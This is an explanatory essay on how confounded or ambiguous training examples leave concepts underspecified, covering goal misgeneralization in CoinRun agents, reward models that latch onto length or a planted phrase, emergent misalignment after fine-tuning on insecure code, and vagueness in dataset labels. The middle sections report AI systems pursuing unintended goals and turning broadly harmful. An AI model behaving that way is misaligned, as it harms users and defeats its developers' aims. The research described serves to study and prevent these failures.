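The essay also lists cases that people reported from their own work. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, had a project to recognize 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days. The trained classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

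In a contest to classify fish in photographs taken on boats, one entrant's network learned to classify the training photographs almost at once but failed on the contest's validation set. The type of fish was predictable from the boat.

Such failures are usually less complete than the one in the tank story. The essay cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier trained on one image collection scored 57% on that collection and 36% on another. The drop was large, but the classifier had still learned something about cars. The essay argues that the problem is real but exaggerated, partly because developers now routinely vary the brightness, color and framing of training images, which makes crude shortcuts harder to learn.

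The insect photographs are an example of a confounded training set, in which two different concepts give the same label to all or nearly all of the examples. Most concepts that fit a training set are too contrived for any real learner to learn, but in a confounded set at least two are easy to learn. Suppose every pedestrian in a company's images is on a crosswalk, and every crosswalk has someone on it. "Person on foot" and "anything on a crosswalk" then fit equally well, and the second may be easier to learn because white stripes look much the same in every picture.

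If every pedestrian in a detector's training images is on a crosswalk, the detector may learn to recognize crosswalks instead of pedestrians. Rechecking the labels would not reveal the problem, because they are all correct. Held-out accuracy would also be high, since the test images have the same crosswalks. The detector might recognize crosswalks even in heavy rain at night, and a larger network might do so more reliably, but both would still miss anyone who crosses elsewhere. Similarly, a probe for honesty may learn to detect truth instead if all the honest statements in its training set are also true.

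### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) deliberately confounded a training set. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. Their agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin.

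The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In later tests with the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The training levels varied widely in layout, which taught the agent to cope with new layouts. Only the coin's position lacked variety. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it much more reliably, and randomizing more levels helped further.

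Several concepts fit the original training levels, including "get the coin", "go to the end wall" and "run right". To separate the last two, the group made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so "run right" describes its behavior best. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, whether or not there was a coin. The two parts of the program learned different concepts from the same rewards, and neither was the intended one.

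In another experiment, the group trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards fit either goal, color or shape, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers had meant shape.

### Why correct rewards are not enough

Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. A system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something its designers did not intend. The rewards in CoinRun were all correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it when it did. The airbag's designers, by contrast, wrote down the wrong condition.

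*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can happen. Training scores each setting of a network's parameters only on the situations that come up in training. Suppose one setting makes the agent pursue the coin and another makes it run right. On every training level, both reach the same place and collect the same 10 points, so their scores are equal. Which setting training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias and on chance, such as the random numbers that training starts from. To tell the two settings apart, the designers would have needed levels on which the two behaviors earned different rewards.

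Shah's group distinguishes this failure from simple incompetence using an agent that has to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, the agent learned to follow an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed that bot skillfully and collected so many penalties, which it could observe, that it would have scored better by standing still.

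The same thing can happen with a few examples in a prompt. The group showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked for their values before answering. When a user asked for 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?" All ten dialogues fit both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask something before you answer".

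An agent can learn the wrong goal even if the two concepts occasionally disagree in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that if situations that separate the wrong goal from the right one are rare, pursuing the wrong goal is still nearly optimal on average. If the coin is somewhere other than the right end in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs right loses at most 1% of the available reward. The paper instead proposes minimizing the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible reward on any level. With idealized training, this provably prevents the problem. Existing training methods of this kind reduce it but sometimes still fail.

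The number of exceptions needed depends on the task. In CoinRun, an exception rate of 2% made a large difference. But when Langosco's group trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese was scattered over quite a large area around that corner.

### How often two correlated qualities disagree

Comparisons between answers can also be confounded. Truthful answers tend to follow instructions well, so an annotator who prefers one answer may be responding to either quality. The comparisons can distinguish the two qualities only when those qualities favor different answers, so it matters how often that happens.

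Let T be answer A's lead over answer B in truthfulness, and I its lead in instruction-following. A negative lead means that B is better. Assume that the two leads have a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution centered on zero, with correlation ρ. After rescaling them to the same spread, one can write

T = U and I = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) V,

where U and V are independent standard normal variables. Now plot each comparison as a point (U, V). The cloud of points is circular, so all directions from the center are equally likely. T is positive in the half of the plane that faces along the U axis. I is positive in a half-plane that is rotated from the first by the angle arccos ρ. The signs of T and I therefore differ only in two wedges, each arccos ρ wide. Out of a full circle of 2π, the wedges take up

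2 arccos(ρ) / 2π = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

The more truthful answer follows instructions less well in half of all comparisons at ρ = 0, about 14% at ρ = 0.9, and 4.5% at ρ = 0.99. A training set of 100,000 comparisons with a correlation of 0.9 would contain about 14,000 such comparisons. But both leads tend to be small in these comparisons, because the wedges lie close to the lines where T and I are zero, so annotators would find them the hardest to judge.

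In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) tested what reward models learn when two qualities are correlated in the training data. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of language model answers scored separately for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated preference labels with a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training set and tested each reward model on new comparisons, some with the same correlation and others with a negative one.

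| Correlation in training | Comparisons in conflict, by the formula | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation rises, ordinary held-out accuracy falls by less than two points, while accuracy on the reversed comparisons falls by almost seven. Confounding explains only part of the difference between the two columns, because even the model trained without any correlation scored nearly five points lower on the reversed comparisons. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback collection is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get by using the data unmodified.

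The normal model shows why held-out accuracy gives so little warning. If the two qualities had a correlation of 0.9, a reward model that scored only truthfulness and ignored the quality with three times the weight would still match 89% of the labels. If the correlation in new comparisons were −0.9, the same reward model would match 21%.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also found this problem in a widely used dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators judged harmlessness on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and helpfulness on ordinary requests, so the standard always matched the type of prompt. The researchers trained three kinds of reward model on data with this pattern, then tested them on applying each standard to the other type of prompt. All three scored just below 55%, where guessing would score 50%.

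### Length and stock phrases

Developers care about this because quality often correlates with things that are easier to detect, such as length or a confident tone. If longer answers are usually better, a reward model can score well by rewarding length. When developers train a language model on its scores, adding words is easier than adding substance, so the training produces answers that are longer but not better.

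Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not help. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theoretical result about direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The result shows that, for a simplified class of models, reliance on an irrelevant feature persists even with unlimited data. This reliance arises if the feature is more common in winning answers, or if differences in the feature correlate with differences in real quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar are more optimistic about unlimited data, and attribute the losses in their experiment to having too few examples that separate the two qualities. The two results rest on different assumptions, but both imply that the useful examples are those that break the correlation. Moya's group adds ties, which are pairs of equally good answers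 that differ only in something irrelevant. Each answer in a tie is marked as the winner half the time.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, measured the effect of a planted shortcut. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in a training set and 20% of the rejected ones. If the additions were independent, the preferred answer was the one with the phrase in 94% of the pairs where only one answer had it. In the test set, preferred and rejected answers were equally likely to have the phrase. A standard reward model scored 59.2% on this test, compared with 70.6% for the same kind of model trained and tested without the phrase. Their own method, which tries to separate relevant from irrelevant features, lost only 1.7 points.

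This was a severe test, because the reward models started from a language model that the group had already trained to use the phrase. In a more natural example from the same paper, the standard reward model and two improved versions tended to give lower scores to longer answers on mathematics problems. Reward models are better known for favoring longer answers, so a developer who corrects for that bias without first checking for it could make the problem worse.

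### Examples of a narrow fault or a broad trait

Examples can also leave unclear how general the intended concept is. An assistant that gives a user code with a hidden security flaw has written insecure code, harmed a user, and acted as a malicious assistant would. Thousands of such examples fit all three descriptions.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) language models on insecure code of this kind. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes a control from that study in which the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, and the effect did not appear. The code was identical, but the user had now asked for it, so the examples no longer fit "harm the user". A remedy called inoculation prompting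 relies on the same idea. Giordani found that training on the two versions would often change a model's parameters in unrelated or even opposite directions.

Later studies produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art and music. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment mostly increased as models fit the narrow training data more closely. They varied the learning-rate schedule for one model trained on financial advice, but found no version that learned the bad advice without the wider misbehavior. They also cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which the broad solution was easier to reach than the narrow one. If that holds generally, the learner's inductive bias favors the broad trait when the examples fit both the broad trait and the narrow one.

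Researchers disagree about what the models learn. Giordani argues that they learn little that is new, and that fine-tuning erodes their earlier safety training. A model fine-tuned on insecure code and the original model, before any safety training, assigned about the same probability to a reply in which an assistant wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The safety-trained model in between assigned it a much lower probability. Zhang's group tested this idea on many more questions and found only partial support. In most cases the fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores differed from the original model's, and across questions the scores correlated at only about 0.3. But training on popular human-written answers to chemistry questions also caused some misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted answers, and erosion explains this more easily than the idea that the models learned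 a malicious trait.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute another account, that the model takes on a harmful persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that had only been told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Averaging prompts in bins of up to 20 and using each model's best-performing layer probably made the correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts.

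Li's group also rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, which cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. Earlier work had suggested that different harmful datasets shift a model's activations in one common direction. The group found this for datasets with similar formats, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. The distance pattern does not refute the persona account, because a model with a broad harmful trait might still show it most on familiar kinds of prompt. The lack of a shared direction is harder to reconcile with that account.

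In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the resulting misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so the training set confounded safety with length. Once the group matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

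Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the effect. Many studies report a single rate of misaligned answers, which depends on the questions, the model judging the answers and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) instead tracks eight behaviors separately and compares each with its level before fine-tuning. Models with similar overall rates often differed in which behaviors had changed, and some models with low overall rates had changed substantially in one or two behaviors. Two studies can therefore report the same rate for models that have learned different concepts.

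## Boundary cases, where the concept itself may give no answer

Developers can repair a confounded training set by adding examples to which the two concepts give different labels, such as pedestrians away from crosswalks. This works only if those examples have a correct label. When a woman pushes a baby across the road in a pram, competent English speakers who can see the whole scene may still be unsure whether to count one pedestrian or two. If the intended concept doesn't settle the question, its extension is incomplete, and even a perfect set of examples could not convey a complete one.

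### Four reasons to hesitate

Sometimes people hesitate because a word is ambiguous, which means it has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes several tests. One is to use the word once for both meanings. "The colors and the feathers are light" sounds like a joke, because "light" means "not dark" for colors and "not heavy" for feathers. Another is to both apply the word to something and deny that it applies, then see whether the result can be true. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true of a riverside, but "she is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" can't be true of anyone. "Aunt" is general rather than ambiguous, because its single meaning covers both mothers' sisters and fathers' sisters.

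A vague word has borderline cases and no clear cutoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "child", which is also ambiguous because it can mean a young person or anyone's offspring. Speakers can remove the ambiguity by saying which they meant, but this doesn't remove the vagueness, because someone who announces that a child is anyone under eighteen is giving the word a new cutoff.

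The test for vagueness is to build a series with steps too small to matter. A one-day-old human is a child. If a human is a child at n days old, it seems that the same human is still a child at n + 1 days. Repeating that step 36,499 times leads to the conclusion that someone about 100 years old is a child. This is the sorites paradox. Other doubtful cases are borderline only relative to a method of finding out. For example, a boy may look borderline obese until his mother calculates his body mass index. In an absolute borderline case, no inquiry could settle the matter.

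The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann described another source of doubt in 1945. Suppose someone finds a cat next door, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the animal grows gigantic, or comes back to life after dying. Waismann asked whether one should then call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. Examining the animal more closely would not settle the question, because nobody who used the word "cat" has ever had to decide such a case. Waismann called this open texture and wrote that most empirical concepts are "not delimited in all possible directions".

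Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the other facts determine whether the word applies. The test is to imagine that features people have always found together no longer occur together. In an example they borrow from Simon Blackburn, "mother" was not vague, but it has no settled application if one woman produces the egg, another carries the fetus and a third raises the baby. More precise rules, such as counting a man as tall from 1.835 meters up, can reduce vagueness but can't remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance which features will separate.

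Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that Waismann's account doesn't properly separate what a word means from what anyone can know, and that it wrongly treats open texture as the possibility of vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts leave open whether open texture is a kind of vagueness or the reverse, but they also advise readers not to put much weight on Waismann's talk of certainty. The question that matters for labeling is what to call the animal once all the facts are known.

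Finally, people may disagree about the standard itself. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a game like skittles, with no points, season or referees. One team bowls for speed, others for direction or spin, and the champions are whichever team plays the game best. Each team's supporters insist that theirs are the true champions, so they are arguing about what good bowling is as well as who does it. Gallie thought that people disagree about "democracy" and "work of art" in the same way. They use such a concept to credit something with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts that people can rank differently, and changing circumstances can modify it unpredictably. Each side also knows that others dispute its use of the word, and has some grasp of their criteria.

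Gallie argued that the teams are contesting one title if they all developed their styles from an exemplar, an earlier team or tradition that they all accept as showing how to play. This was his answer to the objection that the supporters are confusing two concepts, fast bowling and straight bowling. We can test for such a dispute by checking whether the two sides still disagree once they know the facts and each other's criteria, and whether they still appeal to a common exemplar. Such a dispute, unlike vagueness, can affect a concept's central cases as well as its borderline ones.

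### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word needs a core of settled meaning, the standard cases that nobody doubts, for people to communicate with it. Around the core is a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard ones and lack others. Logic doesn't decide these cases. Situations do not arrive "neatly labeled", Hart wrote, so someone has to take responsibility for classifying them.

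Hart also described a bad way to decide boundary cases. A judge might think of an ordinary car, notice that it runs on land, can carry a person and propels itself, and treat those three features as the definition of a vehicle. The rule would then ban electric toy cars from the park but allow bicycles and airplanes. A classifier trained only on cars and on things quite unlike cars could learn the same definition.

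In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart compared teaching by example with teaching by rule. A father takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used, how quickly he moved, or that he put the hat under the seat. The rule "Every man must take off his hat on entering a church" removes those doubts by naming the feature that counts.

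Hart thought this advantage was smaller than it looks. In borderline cases, the general word does little more than point to the plain case as an example, and whoever applies the rule has to judge whether the new case is similar enough in the relevant respects. Further rules about interpretation don't remove the need for this judgment, because they contain general words too. So replacing a training set with a written definition would help with many cases but leave much the same question at the boundary.

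Hart took the term "open texture" from Waismann, but *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) argues that Hart applied it to something different and closer to ordinary vagueness. The difference matters in practice to anyone writing labels. A team can list bicycles, roller skates, and the electric wheelchairs, Segways and hoverboards mentioned in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022), and decide about each of them today, but nobody can list unforeseen cases like Waismann's giant cat in advance.

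The importance of boundary cases is easy to exaggerate. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart was answering American legal realists, who he thought overestimated how uncertain the law is because they studied difficult appeals. A list of puzzles about pedestrians can likewise make the concept seem more uncertain than it is, because most people near a car are just walking, not pushing anything.

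### Pedestrians, harm and honesty

A person pushing a bicycle is on foot, so in ordinary usage they are fairly clearly a pedestrian. The case becomes vague when they put one foot on a pedal and push off with the other, then push less often, then swing a leg over the saddle, because they don't seem to become a cyclist at any single moment.

Pedestrians usually travel along the sidewalk, at walking pace and on foot. A wheelchair user may do the first two but not the third. Shapiro and Roberts note that people can respond to such a case by deciding whether the word applies, letting it take on a second meaning, or coining new terms. New York's legislators decided to include wheelchair users as pedestrians, and few people would now hesitate to do the same. A powered chair traveling in the road at 30 km/h would reopen the question.

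The doubt about the baby in the pram arises because speakers have settled habits for people who walk and for the things they push, but not for a person whom someone else pushes. No series of small steps leads up to it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 definition of vagueness would cover this case too, since it is uncertain whether the speaker would have included the baby, and the uncertainty comes from the speaker's own unsettled habits. The four notions therefore overlap, and which one we apply to the pram matters less than the fact that a better photograph would not resolve the doubt.

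A mannequin is a borderline case only when the photograph doesn't show that it is plastic. People who know what it is don't hesitate to say it isn't a pedestrian, so a better photograph would help. A humanoid robot walking to the shops would be a harder case, because it walks like a pedestrian and has a pedestrian's errand, but isn't a person.

Suppose a user asks a language model for a comic sketch mocking the founder of a religion. Some people would call the sketch "harmful" because they consider deep offense to believers a harm. Others don't, or think refusing to write satire does more damage. Both sides can know everything about the sketch and understand each other's criteria, and still disagree. This looks like essential contestedness, though Gallie's account covers valued achievements and so fits "harmless" better than "harmful". Also, the two sides contest a single concept only if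 they share an exemplar, such as physical injury, and extend it differently. If one side means injury and the other means disrespect, the word is ambiguous, and two labels would serve better than one.

The word "honest" shows open texture when people apply it to a language model. Suppose a model answers yes to a question, then no when the question is reworded. When we call a person honest or dishonest, we normally assume that they have a belief and either state it or hide it. The model may have no single belief to state or hide, and people who learned the word from human conversation have not had to decide whether either answer would be honest in that case.

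### Whether anything fixes the answer

These cases suggest a general argument:

1. Whether a concept applies to a case depends on how people have used and defined it, together with the facts about the case.
2. For some possible cases, all past use and every definition so far fit both answers, and no further fact about the case favors either.
3. In those cases, nothing makes either answer correct.
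4. An intended concept that leaves such cases open has no complete extension for examples to convey.

The argument doesn't question clear cases of the concept, so it is more modest than the puzzle about quus, which casts doubt on even simple sums. The disputed part of the argument is its second step.

Epistemicists deny that step for vague words. They hold that there is a sharp cutoff but that nobody can know where it is. They argue from the sorites paradox. A one-day-old is a child and a 100-year-old isn't, so it must be false that every child is still a child a day later. In standard logic, it follows that for some number n, a person is a child at n days old but not at n + 1.

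Timothy Williamson explains that nobody can identify the last day of someone's childhood because knowledge needs a margin for error. Anyone who correctly judged that the person was still a child on that day would be right by luck, and so would not know it. Where the line falls depends on how a great many speakers use the word "child", which makes it about as hard to work out as the weather months ahead.

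Most philosophers find this incredible. Hartry Field remarks that if there were a threshold for being old, a man could rationally fear that he had just passed it, and he can't. The argument from logic is also weaker than it looks, because supervaluationists keep the theorems of standard logic without a hidden line. They count a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. "He is tall or he is not tall" is therefore true, while "he is tall", applied to a borderline man, is neither true nor false. The drawback is that "there is a last day of childhood" is also true, although no particular day can truly be called the last.

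Even if epistemicism is right, it doesn't help annotators, because a label on a borderline case would be correct or incorrect but nobody could find out which. The true answer also might not be useful. Williamson suggests that a statement is false if nothing makes it true. On this view, if nothing in past usage makes the baby in the pram a pedestrian, then the baby isn't one, but a car company would be making a serious mistake if it trained its detector not to count babies in prams as pedestrians.

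Another reply is that people can intend a concept to follow the nature of a thing and leave experts to discover that nature. Waismann imagined a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers would now say that whether this metal is gold depends on its atomic number, and that this was so before anyone knew about atomic numbers. Biologists might settle the case of the giant cat in a similar way. Some questions that seem empty also have answers. For example, a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends.

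Shapiro and Roberts point out limits to this reply. How people classify things depends on what they are doing. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. It also isn't obvious what makes a word refer to a natural category. "Human" may be such a word, but "pedestrian" describes a role in traffic, so scientists can't discover whether a baby in a pram is one. The available experts on that question are legislators, and those in New York and California have decided it differently. The reply works in part for harm. Toxicologists can discover what dose of a painkiller damages the liver, but not whether offense counts as harm.

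### What the label is for

Lon Fuller, who answered Hart in the same law review in 1958, argued that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Or suppose a station bans sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. Fuller thought the words alone could not settle either case.

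Schauer thinks these examples count against Fuller's theory. The truck is a striking case only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies instead, nobody would have seen any difficulty. Similarly, the passenger is asleep whatever the purpose of the ban. Words get their meaning from general use, and the purpose of a particular rule can add to that meaning or conflict with it. An engineer who asks what the label "pedestrian" is for may therefore end up with a different concept from the one the word expresses.

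That can be an improvement. If the label is there so that the car doesn't hit anyone, it applies to the person with the bicycle, the wheelchair user and the baby, but not to the mannequin. The vagueness about the bicycle also stops mattering, because the car must not hit the rider at any stage of mounting. Hart's chapter explains why purpose works well here. Almost nothing outweighs the importance of protecting life, so lawmakers can forbid killing in advance, with a few simple exceptions such as self-defense, rather than weigh each killing separately.

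Knowing what a label is for is less helpful in deciding a boundary case when the label has two uses. A self-driving car may use the label "pedestrian" both to decide when to brake and to predict where people will go. Someone pushing a bicycle belongs with pedestrians for braking, but a separate category may be better for prediction because that person may get on the bicycle and speed away.

The purpose itself can also be unsettled. The lawmakers who banned vehicles from Hart's park chose quiet over drivers' convenience, but they never weighed quiet against the pleasure of children with electric toy cars, because nobody had thought of such cars. Hart called this an "indeterminacy of aim" and held that deciding the new case makes the aim more definite. The walking robot raises the same problem. Braking hard would save the robot but might injure a passenger, and "don't hit anyone" doesn't settle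 how much risk to people is acceptable to save a machine.

The purpose of the label "harmful" gives little help with boundary cases, because the purpose is to prevent harm, and the question is what counts as harm. Hart made a similar point about the legal duty to take reasonable care. People want protection from injury, but they would not sacrifice all their other interests for it, and they have not decided how much they would give up until a case arises. This duty is a closer analogy for the comic sketch than the rule against killing is. Developers can still choose a policy on satire, but they would be adding to what they intended.

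### Forcing a yes or a no

Most labeling tasks require an answer even when the concept doesn't give one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* models "tall", for adult men, with a threshold that follows a bell curve centered on 180 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 5 centimeters. Suppose each annotator independently draws a threshold from that curve and answers yes if the man in the picture is taller than that. A developer can keep one annotator's answer or take a majority vote.

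| Height | One annotator says "tall" | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 cm | 16% | 3% | about 0% |
| 178 cm | 34% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 180 cm | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 182 cm | 66% | 77% | 99.9% |
| 185 cm | 84% | 97% | about 100% |

With one label per picture, the share of men labeled "tall" still rises gradually with height across many pictures, but each label on a borderline man is close to random and can't be distinguished from a careless mistake. Voting makes the labels more consistent by making that rise much steeper. With 101 annotators, there is almost a sharp cutoff at 180 centimeters, which no annotator intended and which isn't part of the meaning of "tall". Such a cutoff may do little harm, since a man of 182 centimeters is barely taller than one of 178.

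If 60 of 101 annotators think the comic sketch is harmful because it mocks a prophet, a majority vote labels it "harmful", and the training set looks just as it would if all 101 had agreed. The model then learns the majority's standard as if everyone shared it. Annotators don't vote on unforeseen cases, so the classifier's inductive bias determines their labels before its developers have considered what those labels should be.

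If the test set is labeled by the same kind of vote, a model that has copied the majority's cutoff of 180 centimeters scores well, but a model with an equally reasonable cutoff of 178 is marked wrong on almost every man between those heights.

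## What labeling guidelines settle and what they leave open

Developers can decide many boundary cases in advance by writing the answers into the annotation guidelines. The makers of driving datasets have done this for wheelchair users, babies in strollers and people pushing bicycles, but their answers differ. In one widely used dataset, the categories annotators used also differ from those scored in the test.

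### Wheelchair users in nuScenes

nuScenes is a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long, which the self-driving company nuTonomy (later Motional) released in full in 2019. Annotators drew a box around each object and assigned it to one of 23 classes. Seven of these are kinds of pedestrian: adults, children, construction workers, police officers, strollers, people in wheelchairs, and people on personal mobility devices such as scooters. For the annotators, then, a wheelchair user was a pedestrian.

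The dataset's detection benchmark, a standard test for comparing detectors, has only ten classes. The supplement to *nuScenes*, the paper that introduced the dataset, includes a table for converting the 23 classes into these ten. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers become "pedestrian". Strollers, wheelchair users and people on personal mobility devices become "void", along with animals and debris.

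The nuScenes team said it merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations because some classes had only a handful. The counts below are from *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card (a standard form for describing a dataset).

| Kind of pedestrian | Boxes | Class in the detection benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | pedestrian |
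| Child | 2,066 | pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | void |
| Police officer | 727 | pedestrian |
| Wheelchair user | 503 | void |
| Person on a personal mobility device | 395 | void |

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because there are more strollers than police officers. The team must also have judged police officers, but not wheelchair users, to be similar to other pedestrians. That is reasonable as a judgment about shape, since a seated person on wheels produces a different laser scan, but a car has to brake for wheelchair users too.

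A detector that misses every wheelchair user therefore loses no points on this benchmark. If the scoring program leaves void boxes out of its answer key, a detector that reports a wheelchair user as a pedestrian even loses points for a false alarm. Probably no one at nuTonomy wanted cars to ignore wheelchair users. But a research group that tunes its detector to rank higher on the leaderboard is working toward the concept "pedestrian, except for wheelchair users, strollers and people on scooters", which nobody stated as the aim.

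In *nuScenes Revisited*, Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) describe how the dataset was made and what came after it, and write that researchers still use many of the standards it set. They criticize how most researchers used KITTI, an earlier driving dataset, comparing results only on cars and neglecting the rare classes. The main nuScenes score avoids this by averaging over all the classes in the benchmark, so bicycles count as much as cars. This doesn't help with the rarest kinds of pedestrian, which are not in the average.

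Moving wheelchair users into the "pedestrian" class would barely change a detector's score. They would make up about 0.2% of the class's boxes, so a detector that missed all of them would lose at most 0.2 percentage points of average precision on pedestrians, and 0.02 points on the average over ten classes. If they had their own class, they would count for an eleventh of that average. But nuScenes has about 40 labeled frames per scene, so its 503 boxes of wheelchair users could show little more than a dozen people, too few for a reliable score. A reliable score would need more data, which other collections don't supply. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labeled over 90,000 people in six driving datasets and found children, wheelchair users and users of personal mobility vehicles "extremely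 underrepresented".

### Other datasets, other pedestrians

Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities, has the classes "person" and "rider" but none called "pedestrian". In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016) define a "person" as a human who would "primarily rely on their legs to move". Someone who relies on a device is a "rider", so wheelchair users share a class with skateboarders, people on horseback and drivers of convertibles.

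The Cityscapes guideline also settles how to label someone getting on a bicycle. Anyone pushing a bicycle counts as a "person", and so does anyone standing beside one with both legs on the same side of it. Annotators can check this in a photograph and will nearly always agree, though presumably nobody thinks it is what "person" means.

Babies are harder to label. The definition of "person" includes them by name because they can't rely on their legs, but a baby in a stroller also relies on a device for movement, which would make the baby a rider. The stroller itself belongs in a leftover class for movable objects such as trash bins and luggage. The published definitions don't specify which rule takes precedence for the baby, so two careful annotators could label the same baby differently.

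In *Mixed Signals*, a 2025 dataset of laser scans, pedestrians are people "traveling on foot", and neither the published definitions nor the instructions to annotators mention wheelchairs. Annotators were to draw a single box around a pedestrian and a stroller, which settles whether to count one pedestrian or two. On other points the two documents conflict. Mopeds are motorcycles in the published definitions but personal mobility vehicles in the annotators' instructions, and electric bikes are bicycles in one and motorcycles in the other. The table for edge cases is blank, and the instructions tell annotators in one place not to label unclear objects and in another to use an "unsure" category that is missing from the list of categories.

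The best category for wheelchair users depends on whether the label is for braking or for prediction, so these datasets can categorize them differently without any being wrong. Problems arise when someone uses a label for a purpose it wasn't made for, or trains one detector on several datasets as if "pedestrian" and "person" meant the same thing in all of them.

### Recording opinions or applying a policy

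Anyone commissioning labels for a word like "hateful" first has to decide whose judgment they want. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In descriptive labeling, annotators give their own view, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive labeling, they apply one written view, whether or not they share it. A sociologist studying attitudes to hate speech would want descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its own policy would want prescriptive ones.

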